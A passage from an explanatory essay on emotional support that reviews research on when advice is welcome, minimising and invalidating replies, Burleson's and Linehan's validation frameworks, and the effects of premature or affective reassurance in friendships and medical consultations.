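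Feng (2014) tested the order in *When Should Advice Be Given?* with 572 American and 540 Chinese students. Each read a conversation and imagined being the person with the problem, either a failed exam or an underpaid part-time job. A friend gave advice in all the conversations, but the emotional support and the questions came before it, came after it or were missing, which made 11 versions for each problem. In one of them, the friend calls the frustration about pay understandable, asks about normal salaries and the company's policy on raises, and then suggests talking to the boss. The students rated the advice from 1 to 7:

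| | Before the advice | After the advice | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 5.74 | 5.49 | 5.15 |
| Questions about the problem | 5.76 | 5.15 | 5.21 |

The same advice therefore seemed better when the friend had prepared for it. Asking questions after the advice was no better than asking none. The students' intention to follow the advice showed much the same pattern. These effects were small. The placement of emotional support explained about 5% of the variation in ratings, and the placement of questions explained about 4%.

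The evidence for putting comfort before questions is weaker than the evidence for putting advice last. Feng reports that advice scored 5.68 for quality when comfort came first and 5.14 when questions did. But these scores come from two of the four versions in which advice followed emotional support, and the average for all four was 5.74. If the groups were of similar size, the other two versions must have averaged about 6.1, higher than the recommended order. Feng's figures for intention to follow the advice were 6.11 and 5.64. The quality and intention figures may be swapped in the paper, since exchanging them removes the discrepancy.

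A more basic limit is that Feng counts the advice in this experiment as solicited, because the person in both problems said they didn't know what to do. Feng plausibly expects preparation to matter more when nobody has asked for advice, but the experiment didn't test this.

There is some evidence from real conversations for the first step, emotional support. *The influence of emotional support quality on advice evaluation* covers 228 people who discussed a current problem with a friend. Those who received better emotional support viewed the advice more favourably, apparently because the support made the advice seem more polite and improved their view of its content. Feng warns against using the three steps as a formula, since a supporter has to keep adjusting to the other person's responses.

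### When people welcome advice

People often respond well to advice. Those who received it in MacGeorge and colleagues' laboratory rated its quality 4.27 out of 5 on average, and most intended to follow it.

In 1990, the psychologists Carolyn Cutrona and Daniel Russell published a theory of optimal matching to predict when practical help suits people best. The prediction depends largely on whether the person can control the stressful event. Someone who can still influence the outcome can use information and practical help. After a bereavement, the person cannot change the outcome, so comfort should help more.

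Many troubles are only partly controllable. Someone who has been dismissed can't undo it but can apply for other jobs, so both comfort and advice are appropriate under the theory, but it doesn't specify which should come first. Feng's experiment is a rough test of the theory, because a student can still ask for a raise but can't reverse a failed exam. American students rated the advice about pay higher than the advice about the exam, as the theory predicts, but Chinese students did the reverse. The two pieces of advice also differed in other ways, so this result doesn't refute the theory, but it does suggest that controllability isn't enough to predict who will welcome advice.

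Culture also affects how people receive advice. Feng and Magen cite research by Chentsova-Dutton and Vaughn, which found that Russians were more likely than European Americans to see advice as part of a supportive relationship and volunteered it more often. The same suggestion may therefore seem intrusive to one person and friendly to another.

Feng expected American students to value the preparation for advice more than Chinese students would, and reports partial support. When the friend offered emotional support, for instance, Americans rated the advice at 5.81 and Chinese students at 5.41. But Americans gave higher ratings overall (5.72 against 5.25), and the benefit of preparation did not differ reliably between the groups. It is safer to conclude that both groups preferred advice that came after some comfort and questions.

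An earlier study by Feng and Erina MacGeorge found that closeness to the adviser was the strongest of several influences on people's willingness to receive advice, ahead of the adviser's expertise and the seriousness of the problem. Close friends who volunteer more advice may therefore be guessing reasonably that the other person will accept it. They still risk being wrong, because someone who is generally willing to take a friend's advice may not want it in the first reply.

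Expertise has a less consistent effect. In MacGeorge and colleagues' study, the friend's expertise, trustworthiness and likeability did not directly affect how people responded, though they made the advice seem more polite and sensible. Laboratory experiments with unfamiliar advisers have found larger effects. MacGeorge and colleagues suggest that people rely more on expertise when they hardly know the adviser and can't judge the advice themselves, as in a first meeting with a lawyer or doctor. The health visitors' expertise did not stop mothers resisting their advice. A new mother knows her own baby, and the visitor's expertise may be part of why she feels inspected.

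### What students want to hear after failing

Teachers have expertise and giving guidance is part of their job, so their responses to a failed exam are a fair test of the case for advice. *What Students Want to Hear After Failure* (Robiullah, Gold and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 153 American students and 45 college instructors. The students imagined that they got a disappointing grade after studying hard and that the instructor noticed their expression. The instructors imagined seeing such a student.

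Both groups judged the same short comments, without seeing the researchers' labels for them. Some were solution-focused, such as an offer to go over how the student had studied. Others validated the disappointment, and others affirmed the student's ability ("You are capable of achieving your goals"). Participants marked the comments they considered effective and the ones they thought instructors commonly made. The percentages are the estimated chances that a participant would mark a comment of each type:

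| Type of comment | Students: effective | Students: common | Instructors: effective | Instructors: common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | 64% | 28% | 50% | 10% |
| Validation | 43% | 46% | 45% | 30% |
| Solution-focused | 36% | 64% | 15% | 52% |

Both groups thus thought that instructors most often made the least helpful comments. The instructors' own answers fitted this view. When asked what they would say to the student, 42% of them wrote something solution-focused and 13% something affirming, yet 47% believed that students would most want affirmation. They had largely guessed right about what students wanted and still wrote something else. This looks much like the righting reflex, although the researchers didn't test why it happened.

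These results favour validation less than the rest of this research might suggest. Students did not rate it reliably higher than solution-focused comments. When they described in their own words what they would have liked to hear, 46% asked for affirmation, 27% for guidance and only 14% for validation, so a sizeable minority wanted advice straight away. The students wrote these answers after rating the comments, and at least one reproduced a comment almost word for word, so the comments probably influenced their answers.

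The comments were also single sentences from an imaginary instructor. "Take this exam result as feedback" offers little advice, and students might rate an hour spent going through the exam paper more highly. Robiullah and colleagues acknowledge that what students prefer may not be what helps them learn. They were mainly interested in the instructor's first response, which may affect whether a student comes back for more detailed help.

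### Telling whether someone wants advice

The clearest sign that someone wants advice is a direct request, such as "What should I do?" or "Should I call her?" Most cases are less clear, and researchers draw the line in different places. Feng treated advice as solicited when a student wondered whether to ask for a raise now or wait, while Feng and Magen treated it as unsolicited when a friend said "I don't know what I'm going to do with my life."

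Both speakers say they don't know something, so professed uncertainty alone is a poor cue. The student, however, has named two options and has to choose between them. The friend adds that everyone else seems to be doing what's right for them, which is harder to answer with a recommendation. A pending decision with specific options is probably a better sign of an indirect request for advice.

People have good reason to ask for advice indirectly, because a direct request admits that they don't know what to do. *Doing being a good parent in the pediatric clinic* (Ranzani, 2024), for example, describes how parents take care to come across as good parents. Someone in that position may describe a difficulty in detail and then stop, hoping the listener will suggest something. Other people describe a difficulty in just as much detail because they want sympathy or company. A list of what they have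 already tried is equally ambiguous, since it may be a request for new ideas or a sign that they don't want any more.

Advice may be a poor fit when the person dwells on what happened and how it felt, or has already made the decision, as Katharine had when she said she wouldn't retake the test. If the supporter has already made a suggestion, "I know", "I've tried that" and a flat "yeah, maybe" are common ways of resisting it, and a better suggestion is unlikely to help.

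When the signs conflict, the supporter can ask, "Do you want ideas, or do you just want to tell me about it?" Feng recommends offering only comfort and questions until it is clear that the person wants advice and that a solution exists. Counsellors trained in motivational interviewing ask permission before offering information and afterwards ask what the person makes of it. But waiting for permission is sometimes wrong. If someone who has just lost her job mentions that she is about to sign away her severance pay, a friend should tell her to stop, whether or not she asked.

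## Minimising: how replies make a feeling smaller or less legitimate

A minimising reply, such as "It's only a job", implies that there isn't much to solve and that the support seeker has misjudged how much the problem should hurt. Even unwelcome advice treats the problem as worth solving. Supporters often mean a minimising reply kindly, since a smaller problem ought to be easier to bear, but the support seeker hasn't agreed that the problem is small.

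### Burleson's scale

The communication researcher Brant Burleson devised a widely used scale for rating comforting messages. It measures verbal person-centredness, which *What to Say When Seeking Support Online* defines as how far a message explicitly acknowledges someone's feelings and helps them reappraise the situation. The scale has nine levels in three tiers. In the low tier, the supporter denies or ignores the feeling. In the middle tier, the supporter offers sympathy or tries to ease the distress, but does not explore the feeling. In the high tier, the supporter helps the person put the feeling into words and make sense of it.

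Suppose a man writes to a friend after missing out on a promotion:

> They gave the team lead job to Marcus. I trained Marcus. I've been doing half of that job since March, and I found out from the group email.

The friend could reply at any of the nine levels:

| Tier | What the friend does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Condemns the feeling | "Don't be so bitter. You should be pleased for him." |
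| Low | Challenges whether the feeling is justified | "It's one promotion. That's no reason to be this upset." |
| Low | Ignores the feeling | "So who's taking over Marcus's old job?" |
| Middle | Distracts him | "Forget about work. Come and watch the match tonight." |
| Middle | Acknowledges the feeling and stops there | "Oh no, I'm so sorry. That's awful." |
| Middle | Explains the event but not the feeling | "They probably wanted someone who's managed a budget." |
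| High | Names the feeling and explains it briefly | "You must be hurt, after training him." |
| High | Explains the feeling more fully | "No wonder you're hurt. You've done half the job for months, and they told you in the same email as everyone else." |
| High | Helps him see the feeling in a wider context | "I think most people would feel used after that. Is it losing the job that bothers you most, or that nobody told you first?" |

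"It's one promotion" is the clearest example of minimising here, but a middle-tier reply can have a similar effect. The remark about budgets may be true, but he didn't ask why they chose Marcus, and he could easily hear the remark as defending the decision.

Much ordinary comfort falls in the middle tier. *Consoling the Bereaved* reports an analysis of 100 sympathy cards in which moderately person-centred messages outnumbered highly person-centred ones. The moderate messages included praise for the dead person and promises of a reunion. This is partly excusable, because card writers can't know what the bereaved person is feeling.

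According to Burleson, high-tier replies help because distress depends partly on how people interpret an event, and they can revise that interpretation by talking about it. If someone asks him what bothers him most, the man might realise that he could do without the job but wants his manager to explain the email. A friend who tells him that it isn't a big deal offers him a new interpretation without the thinking that would make it convincing.

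A meta-analysis of 23 studies supports the scale. More person-centred messages worked better, both in people's ratings of helpfulness and in measures of actual improvement. The link with actual improvement was weaker, so studies that only ask people to rate messages probably overstate how much comfort the messages bring. The link was also weaker in experiments where participants talked to a confederate, someone the researchers had trained to respond in a set way. *Say you'll be there* notes that much of this research relies on confederates, which leaves less evidence about what friends say to each other in real conversations.

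Low-tier replies can also make people angry. Penn State's *Validation may be best way to support stressed out friends and family* (2020) describes an experiment by Xi Tian and colleagues with married adults who had recently argued with their spouses. Participants imagined hearing one of several messages from someone they knew. Those given the least person-centred messages found them domineering and silently criticised them as they read. People resist unsolicited advice in a similar way and for much the same reason, since "Don't be upset" also tells them what to do.

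### Linehan on invalidation

Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy for people who were suicidal or had borderline personality disorder, which involves intense, unstable emotions and turbulent relationships. Therapists using it balance validation with pressure to change. In an invalidating environment, as she describes it, others tell a person that they are wrong about their own experience and attribute that experience to traits that people disapprove of. Telling the man who missed the promotion "You're not hurt, you're jealous" would do both.

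Linehan thought that some people are emotionally vulnerable from the start, meaning that they react quickly and strongly and take a long time to calm down. Erikson (2011), in *Evaluating the Effect of Interpersonal Responding on Emotional Sensitivity and Reactivity*, describes how this vulnerability and invalidation reinforce each other. A very upset person expresses the feeling inaccurately or in an extreme way, and someone answers, "You're overreacting." This upsets the person more, making another outburst and another dismissal more likely. If Linehan is right, repeatedly dismissing someone's feelings helps produce the exaggerated reactions that seem to justify dismissing them.

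She later described six levels of validation. Applied to the promotion, they might look like this:

1. Paying attention. The friend reads the whole message and asks about it.
2. Reflecting accurately. "So you found out when everyone else did."
3. Putting the unspoken part into words. "I'd guess it was humiliating as well."
4. Making sense of the reaction through the person's history. "This happened at your last company too, so I can see why it hit you so hard."
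5. Treating the reaction as reasonable in the present circumstances. "You trained him. Anyone would be upset."
6. Being genuine, and treating the person as an equal. "Ouch. I'd be furious. What are you going to say to her?"

The fourth level can go wrong if the supporter stops there. Telling the man that he is upset because of his last company may imply that the present situation doesn't warrant being upset. At the fifth level, the supporter avoids this by explaining the feeling in terms of what has just happened.

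At the sixth level, according to Triangle Area DBT's *Validation by the Six Levels*, the supporter does not treat the other person as fragile or incapable. Erikson calls kind responses that support a person's unhelpful behaviour "fragilizing" and counts them as invalidating. If the friend told the man he was in no state to speak to his manager, the friend would be taking his hurt seriously but underestimating him.

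### Validating and invalidating replies in the laboratory

Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti tested the immediate effects of such replies in an experiment published in 2011. They gave 70 students stressful mental arithmetic and randomly assigned them to receive validating or invalidating feedback. Throughout the task, they recorded the students' heart rate, breathing rate and skin conductance, a common measure of arousal that rises with sweating. The students also reported how they felt.

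Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *The who and what of validation*, give the most detailed summary of the results:

| Measure | Validating replies | Invalidating replies |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | No significant change | Increased |
| Heart rate | Decreased | Increased |
| Skin conductance | Increased | Increased more steeply |

Erikson's summary is more favourable to validation. Erikson reports that students who received validating replies became calmer on both the physical measures and their own reports, while the others stayed highly aroused. Kuo and colleagues' account is probably the better guide, because Erikson was writing before the paper came out. In both accounts, students were worse off after invalidating replies.

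The experiment had no group without feedback, so the difference could mean that validation soothed people, that invalidation upset them, or both. Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues added one in *The Power of Invalidating Communication*. They gave 90 healthy volunteers three arithmetic tasks that nobody could finish in the time allowed. After each task, a third described their feelings to an experimenter who replied with validating statements such as "I felt exactly the same way when I did the task". Another third heard invalidating statements such as "you shouldn't be as stressed/frustrated as this". The rest typed their feelings into an online form and got no reply.

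Greville-Harris and colleagues found that validation was no better than no feedback on most measures. Heart rate rose over the tasks in the invalidated group compared with the other two groups, and invalidated volunteers felt less safe. Of the ten people who said they wouldn't take part again, eight had received invalidating replies. The invalidated group also reported more negative feelings than the validated group, but not reliably more than the group with no feedback. The researchers concluded that avoiding invalidation may matter more than offering validation.

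That conclusion fits the results, but it may not apply to friends. Volunteers who got no feedback still gave the experimenter 4.18 out of 5 for making them feel understood and accepted, compared with 4.75 in the validated group and 2.26 in the invalidated group. They had reported their feelings on a form and had no reason to expect an answer, whereas a man who tells a friend about a lost promotion expects one and would probably take silence as a reply.

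Erikson ran a similar experiment with 130 students who had varying degrees of borderline features. Students with more of these features reacted more emotionally to both validating and invalidating feedback, so validation did not remove the difference. After invalidation, they were also slower than other students to recognise emotions in faces. This does not fit easily with Linehan's theory, which suggests that people who are highly sensitive to emotion would recognise it unusually quickly.

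### Minimising in everyday life

Few friends are as blunt as these experimenters. To measure what people actually encounter, Kathleen Ingram and colleagues published the Unsupportive Social Interactions Inventory in 2001. It asks people to think of a stressful event and rate how much they received each of 24 upsetting responses from others. The responses fall into four types:

- Distancing means withdrawing from the person, for example by changing the subject before they are ready or refusing to take them seriously.
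- Bumbling covers awkward or intrusive attempts to help. The supporter may seem afraid of saying the wrong thing.
- Minimising includes telling people to look on the bright side, to keep their chin up, or that they are overreacting.
- Blaming means finding fault, as with "I told you so" or pointed questions about the person's part in the event.

The minimising items in Ingram and colleagues' inventory of unsupportive responses include cheerful remarks as well as dismissive ones, and chatbots often make the cheerful kind. They found that people who reported more unsupportive responses had more psychological and physical symptoms, even after allowing for how stressful the event was and how much good support they had. But people who already feel low may notice or remember bad responses more readily, so we can't tell from the inventory how much of the harm the responses caused.

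People also often complain of minimising after much worse events. *Social network responses to victims of potentially traumatic events* (Saan, van Wesel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers based on interviews and similar material from 2,799 victims of violence, accidents and disasters. Some relatives and friends minimised sexual or domestic violence, or treated it as normal. Others put a time limit on distress. Disaster victims recalled hints such as "are you not well yet?", and one man resented being told that he had only lost "things". *Consoling the Bereaved* cites research in which 105 bereaved young adults ranked minimising, along with advice, as generally unhelpful.

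Medical researchers use the word "invalidation" for many of the same experiences. Lerch and Stille (2026), in *What do we know about medical invalidation and related concepts*, found 158 studies of patients who felt dismissed or disbelieved, but only 40 clearly defined what they were studying. One common definition, from Kool and colleagues, includes lecturing and overprotecting patients as well as denying their illness. That definition covers more than minimising, since an overprotective relative treats the illness as a bigger obstacle than the patient does.

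Lerch and Stille also distinguish invalidation from gaslighting, in which someone manipulates another person into doubting their own perceptions. Invalidation is often unintentional. A doctor who says "It's nothing serious" may believe it and mean to help.

### What minimising resembles

Greville-Harris and colleagues' experiment used "Lots of people feel that way" as a validating statement, although it can sound minimising. Erikson's experimenters compared students with other participants in both conditions. In the validating condition, they might present a student's reaction as normal by saying that most other participants had felt exactly the same. In the invalidating condition, they might present it as excessive by saying, "Other people were frustrated, but not as much as you seem to be."

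It also matters whether the supporter calls the reaction or the event common. A supporter who says "Most people would be hurt by that" is telling the man that his reaction makes sense, while one who says "People miss out on promotions all the time" is calling the event ordinary and leaving him to explain why he is so upset. The relatives who treated violence as normal made a far more serious version of the second remark.

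Some people do find it a relief to learn that they aren't alone. In *Seeking help for depression from family and friends* (Griffiths, Crisp and colleagues, 2011), 417 Australians who had turned to people close to them described the advantages and disadvantages of doing so. One woman with postnatal depression was glad to find herself "almost in the majority". But only seven people mentioned this kind of benefit, compared with 55 who valued being understood.

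Kuo and colleagues tested whether simply learning that a reaction is common helps. They had 126 students listen to stories in which their mother rejected them over poor marks or they embarrassed themselves in a job interview. A computer then told the students that either 90% or only 10% of others had reported the same main emotion. Among students who mainly felt shame or sadness, those who generally had more trouble managing their emotions benefited more from the 90% message. Among students who mainly felt afraid, the pattern was reversed. Perhaps shame eases when people learn that others share it, while a frightened person still has the same thing to fear. The groups were small, and seeing a figure on a screen for ten seconds is a poor substitute for hearing a person say that the feeling makes sense.

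Offering another perspective is harder to distinguish from minimising, because both invite the person to see the event differently. Burleson puts helping someone gain perspective at the top of his scale. In Griffiths and colleagues' study, 26 respondents valued help in appraising their situation, and some said it let them see things more positively or gave them a "reality check".

Whether a new perspective minimises a feeling depends partly on whether it still treats the feeling as legitimate. Penn State suggests telling a stressed friend that their stress is understandable because the matter is important to them. The man's friend might similarly say, "I think it stings this much because you're good at that job and you wanted it." He can consider this and disagree. "There'll be other promotions" also offers a perspective, and he might reach it himself by the weekend, but a friend who opens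 with it is asking him to skip being disappointed.

People do sometimes exaggerate. Suppose the man adds, "Nobody there has ever valued a single thing I've done," and his friend knows that his manager fought to get him a raise in January. The friend could say, "I can see why it feels like that today. She did fight for your raise, though." This disputes the claim but not the hurt, whereas "You're being dramatic" disputes both. Erikson explains that validation in Linehan's sense is compatible with "invalidating the invalid", or withholding support from what isn't accurate or useful. The laboratory experiments don't test this, because the experimenters assigned replies at random, regardless of whether anyone had exaggerated.

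The friend also needs to know the facts. Without the story about the raise, the friend has only a strong statement from someone who is upset, and this may just be his way of saying how bad he feels. Asking a question such as "Has she always been like this?" would be safer than correcting him.

### One reply, heard two ways

Research on couples living with chronic pain shows how much people can disagree about the same response. Akbari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations of partners' responses to pain behaviours*, separately interviewed 27 people in Tehran with long-term back pain and their partners. Each interviewee considered eight short scenes in which someone in pain struggles with a task and their partner responds, for example by taking over, suggesting another way to do it or encouraging them to carry on.

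When a partner took over the task, many patients saw it as a sign of understanding. One man said, "Helping means understanding." But another thought the partner might be implying that the patient was weak. Suggestions for solving the problem also divided patients, with some hearing encouragement and others a lack of respect. Partners rarely saw either response as invalidating. They were also more willing than patients to see good intentions in a partner who did nothing, and some described such a partner as encouraging independence.

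When patients and partners both disapproved of a response, they often explained it differently. Partners tended to attribute ignoring or irritation to exhaustion from years of caring for someone, while patients more often saw disbelief or resentment. The partners may have been excusing their own behaviour, or they may have been tired in a way the patients hadn't noticed.

Inviting the person to talk about the pain was the only response that nobody called invalidating. But some patients who saw it as kind didn't want it for themselves, and preferred practical help or a distraction. One man saw help as a sign of empathy but said he would dislike receiving it because, as a man, he wanted to do his own tasks. A small group of Iranian couples was reacting to imaginary scenes, so the findings can't show how often such misunderstandings happen at home. They do suggest that you can't always tell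 from the words of a reply whether the person receiving it will find it dismissive.

Studies that observe couples find that invalidation usually goes with worse outcomes, while validation is less consistently linked to better ones. Teichmüller, Galstyan and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy and validation in chronic pain couples*, summarise several studies in which researchers filmed couples and coded what they said. In one study of 92 couples, spouses who were more validating had somewhat more satisfied partners (a correlation of 0.24). In another study of 95 couples, both partners felt more helpless about the pain when the spouse was more invalidating, but the spouse's validation was unrelated to anything the researchers measured.

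A third study, of 78 couples, found the opposite of what one would expect when the man was the patient. The more his wife validated him while they discussed a disagreement, the more pain he reported (0.44) and the less satisfied the couple were with the marriage (−0.35). Wives may have been more validating because their husbands were in more pain. Some of these men, like the one in Tehran, may also have heard sympathy as a comment on what they could no longer do.

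## Reassurance that comes before understanding

A supporter who offers reassurance, unlike one who minimises, may accept that the trouble is serious but predict that it will turn out well. People often want to hear this. But a supporter can't usefully say that something won't happen without knowing what the other person fears, so the effect of reassurance depends heavily on when it comes.

### A quarrel with a sister

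Suppose a woman writes to a friend:

> Terrible row with my sister last night. She put the phone down on me.

A woman messages a friend that she has quarrelled with her sister, and the friend replies, "You two always make up." The friend has guessed that she is afraid of losing her sister. She may instead be ashamed of something she said, too angry to want to make up, or wondering who will now drive their father to hospital on Thursday. Even if the guess is right, the friend has treated the matter as settled, so to say more she would have to argue that things are worse than the friend thinks. She may also conclude that the friend would rather not hear about it, since the friend didn't ask what happened. She writes, "Yeah, I expect so," and changes the subject.

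Now suppose the friend's first reply is "Oh no, what happened?" In the third message, the woman explains that she and her sister argued about who would have their father at Christmas, and that she accused her sister of doing nothing for him since their mother died. The friend says it sounds like a painful call and asks what is bothering her most this morning. She answers, "Dad fell out with his brother over a house and they didn't speak for eleven years. I'm scared this is how it starts."

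If the friend now writes, "You two always make up," the reassurance addresses her fear directly, and she knows that the friend has heard the worst of it and still thinks so. The friend could add evidence: "You didn't speak for a week after the wedding, and then she turned up with a cake."

The same reassurance in the sixth message would still have missed the point if the fifth had been "I'm not even sorry, I meant every word." The friend also shouldn't say that the sisters usually make up if they don't.

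### Hints that doctors pass over

In *A model of empathic communication in the medical interview*, Suchman, Markakis and colleagues (1997) studied 11 transcripts and 12 videotapes of visits to 21 primary care doctors. Patients seldom stated an emotion outright without prompting, but they often hinted at one. If the doctor invited them to go on, they might say what was troubling them, which gave the doctor something definite to acknowledge.

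In most of the visits, the doctors did not respond to patients' hints or direct statements of emotion and returned to the previous topic, usually the symptoms. Some patients then raised the matter again, sometimes repeatedly and with growing intensity. Because these doctors were mostly changing the subject, the study is better evidence of how worries emerge than of how reassurance works. It is also small, and the researchers settled their classifications by discussion. Still, it suggests that early reassurance easily misses the worry because the supporter has heard only a hint of it. Markakis, one of Suchman's co-authors, advises doctors in *Physicians must tap into patients emotions* to say something like "OK, yes" and let the full story emerge before attempting an empathic response.

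Peter Maguire, a British professor of psychiatric oncology, studied what he called blocking behaviours, by which doctors and nurses stop patients from saying more. Maguire and Pitceathly (2002), in *Key communication skills and how to acquire them*, list five:

- offering advice and reassurance before identifying the main problems
- explaining away distress as normal
- attending only to physical matters
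- switching the topic
- "jollying" patients along.

Stock calming phrases, which OpenAI has tried to remove from its chatbot's replies, can close a subject in much the same way.

Maguire and Pitceathly attribute blocking largely to doctors' fear that questions about feelings will release distress they can't handle, take up too much time or wear them down. Blocking gives patients another reason to hold back, on top of their own reasons, such as not wanting to seem pathetic or ungrateful.

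In *Helping cancer patients disclose their concerns*, Maguire, Faulkner and colleagues (1996) had 206 health professionals interview a simulated patient before and after a training workshop. Each interviewer had 20 minutes to establish the patient's current problems, and trained raters scored the transcripts remark by remark. Patients disclosed more when interviewers asked open questions, clarified psychological matters, summarised, made educated guesses and expressed empathy. They disclosed less when interviewers asked leading questions, concentrated on physical matters or moved into giving advice and reassurance. These were correlations, so some interviewers may have offered reassurance because the conversation was already going badly. Simulated patients may also disclose more or less readily than real ones.

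A related study, *Helping health professionals involved in cancer care acquire key interviewing skills* (Maguire, Booth and colleagues, 1996), followed 169 professionals for six months after similar workshops. The professionals gave less premature advice and asked more open and psychological questions, but they made no more empathic statements than before. Even so, the proportion who could identify at least 60% of the patient's main problems rose from 44% to 70%. The improvement may have had other causes, but the result suggests that supporters can learn much more about someone's worries without making more empathic statements.

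Maguire and Pitceathly also recommend making educated guesses about what a patient feels, because even a wrong guess shows that the doctor is trying to understand. The woman could easily correct a guess such as "Are you worried that she won't forgive you?" Her friend made the same guess in saying "You two always make up", but to correct it the woman would have to reject an attempt to comfort her.

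### Cues, concerns and room to say more

Researchers can code these exchanges with the Verona Coding Definitions of Emotional Sequences, or VR-CoDES. The coder first looks for concerns and cues. A concern is a clear statement of a current or recent unpleasant emotion, such as "I'm scared this is how it starts," while a cue only hints at one. *Patient Expression of Emotions and Neurologist Responses in First Multiple Sclerosis Consultations* describes seven kinds of cue, including vague words for a feeling, metaphors, swearing, and mentions of poor sleep or concentration. A neutral remark can also be a cue if it concerns something potentially upsetting and stands out from the rest of the story, as "She put the phone down on me" probably does.

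The coder also notes who brought up the emotion. *Affective communication with patients with limited health literacy in the palliative phase* explains that the system separates cues and concerns the professional invited from those the patient volunteered. By this rule, the woman volunteered the cue in her first message, but her friend's questions invited the concern in the fifth.

Next, the coder classifies the response by whether it refers explicitly to the cue or concern and whether it gives or reduces room to say more. Here is how the friend's possible replies to the first message might be classified:

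| | Gives room | Reduces room |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the quarrel | "She put the phone down on you? What happened?" | "Don't worry about the row. You two always make up." |
| Doesn't refer to it | "Oh no. Go on." | "Are you still free on Saturday?" |

The manual published by EACH (2021), an international association for communication in healthcare, divides these four groups into more specific codes. Ignoring, postponing, and giving information or advice can all reduce the patient's room to say more. The manual codes silence as giving room. This makes sense in a consultation, where the patient can see the doctor waiting, but in a text conversation silence may mean that the friend has put the phone down.

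Del Piccolo, Goss and colleagues (2010), in *Development of the Verona coding definitions of emotional sequences*, report 93% agreement on the 17 response codes. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.90 out of a possible 1. *Communication quality between parents and siblings of children with chronic disorders* later extends the system from medical consultations to family conversations, and divides the replies that give room into listening, validating and exploring.

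*How Do Medical Students Respond to Emotional Cues and Concerns* analyses practical exams with simulated patients. Students tended to give patients room to say more when they described their emotions in vague words, but to reduce that room when they mentioned physical or mental signs of distress, such as poor sleep. Students were also more likely to reduce it near the end of the consultation, after longer speeches, and as patients gave more cues. Exam conditions may explain some of this.

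A reply that gives someone less room to say more isn't necessarily misattuned. "You two always make up" still reduces that room at the sixth message, but by then the woman has said what frightens her and may be glad to stop. Giving room can also have drawbacks. *How are emotional distress and reassurance expressed in medical consultations* cites research linking it to better rapport but lower satisfaction with treatment, and notes that it can signal to patients that something unpleasant is coming. A coder can therefore use VR-CoDES to identify whether a reply leaves a subject open, but needs the earlier conversation to judge whether it should stay open.

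### Does reassurance lower anxiety?

Reassurance is routine in medicine. In *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, Stark, Kiely and colleagues (2004) recorded two consultations with each of 95 people in Leeds whose breast or testicular cancer was in remission. Doctors gave some form of reassurance in 97% of the consultations, and in about half they offered it before the patient had raised a concern, with remarks such as "you look well". Patients' anxiety fell immediately after the first consultation, whatever kind of reassurance they heard, but returned to its earlier level by the next appointment.

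Among the most anxious patients, anxiety rose by the next appointment after more of this unprompted reassurance and fell after less. Doctors did not give anxious patients more unprompted reassurance than others, so they were probably not just responding to visible anxiety. But the study was small and observational, and across all the patients the link was not reliable after Stark and colleagues adjusted for other factors.

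Timing can't explain all the results. Patients were also more anxious a week later if the doctor had responded to their symptoms with a plan, such as further tests. This reassurance followed a concern, but offering tests may suggest that there is something to find.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of reassurance that doctors give. Affective reassurance offers comfort through warmth, empathy and general statements such as "I don't think you should worry." Cognitive reassurance offers information that addresses the fear, for example by explaining a symptom, ruling out a serious disease or describing what will probably happen next. Coia and Morley proposed in 1998 that affective reassurance works quickly but wears off, while cognitive reassurance lasts because it changes what the patient believes. They also thought that comfort could make information less effective, since a patient who already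 feels better has less reason to think an explanation through.

Pincus, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care*, reviewed 16 studies to compare the two kinds of reassurance. In eight studies, patients who received more cognitive reassurance left the consultation more satisfied, better able to cope or less concerned. In seven studies such patients' symptoms later improved more, and in three they used less healthcare, though two studies found no link between cognitive reassurance and symptoms.

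The results for affective reassurance were less encouraging. It was associated with higher satisfaction in some studies and lower satisfaction or greater concern in others. In three of the better studies, patients who received more of it had worse symptoms or improved less. One of these studies followed 263 Dutch patients with minor ailments. Those whose doctors gave a clear explanation and a good prognosis were less anxious afterwards and felt better two weeks later, while those whose doctors listened more actively felt slightly worse.

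These findings don't show that doctors should listen less. Only eight of the 16 studies measured both kinds of reassurance, and all of them were observational, so doctors may have shown more sympathy to patients who were doing badly. Two of the three studies that found worse outcomes adjusted for patients' initial health, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The affective category is also very broad. It includes both recognising and responding to a patient's distress and telling the patient not to worry, which may cut the patient off. Pincus and colleagues treat finding out the patient's concerns as a separate step that has to come before either kind of reassurance.

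Later researchers have divided the affective category. *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions* separates relationship building from generic reassurance, and reports that both, along with information gathering and cognitive reassurance, are linked to patient outcomes. In *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes*, patients who reported more generic reassurance felt better able to cope after seeing the doctor and had slightly less pain three months later. Generic reassurance may therefore help, at least for back pain.

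Friends rarely have the kind of evidence a doctor has for a prognosis. No test can show whether two sisters will be speaking at Christmas, so the story about the cake is about as close as the friend can get to cognitive reassurance. The friend could choose that story only after hearing about the eleven-year silence, whereas anyone can say "Don't worry" without knowing anything about the problem. This may be why people who reassure early tend to be vague.

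### When comfort is not enough

Once the friend understands the worry, treating it as reasonable and keeping her company may not be enough. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, tested whether this kind of sympathy helps people recover from something upsetting. They had 89 psychology students each bring a friend, partner or sibling to the laboratory. The guest watched a nine-and-a-half-minute video about child prostitution, Nazi concentration camps and cruelty to animals at livestock markets. The student, who hadn't seen the video, then talked to the guest for five to ten minutes.

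Nils and Rimé randomly assigned the pairs to four conditions. They told some students to be empathic and sympathetic, and others to stay emotionally neutral. In each group, about half also offered a more hopeful way to see the video, while the rest gave no opinion. Those who offered the hopeful view pointed out that the footage had helped to change laws, close the markets and bring Nazis to trial, and that people are also capable of great good.

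The guests rated how much the video had upset them, from 1 to 10, and how close they felt to the student, from 1 to 7. They did this straight after the conversation and again two days later, when they had watched the video a second time:

| What the student offered | Upset, same day | Upset, two days later | Closeness, same day | Closeness, two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy and a new perspective | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 | 6.05 |
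| Sympathy only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 | 6.40 |
| A new perspective only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 | 6.15 |
| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 | 6.00 |

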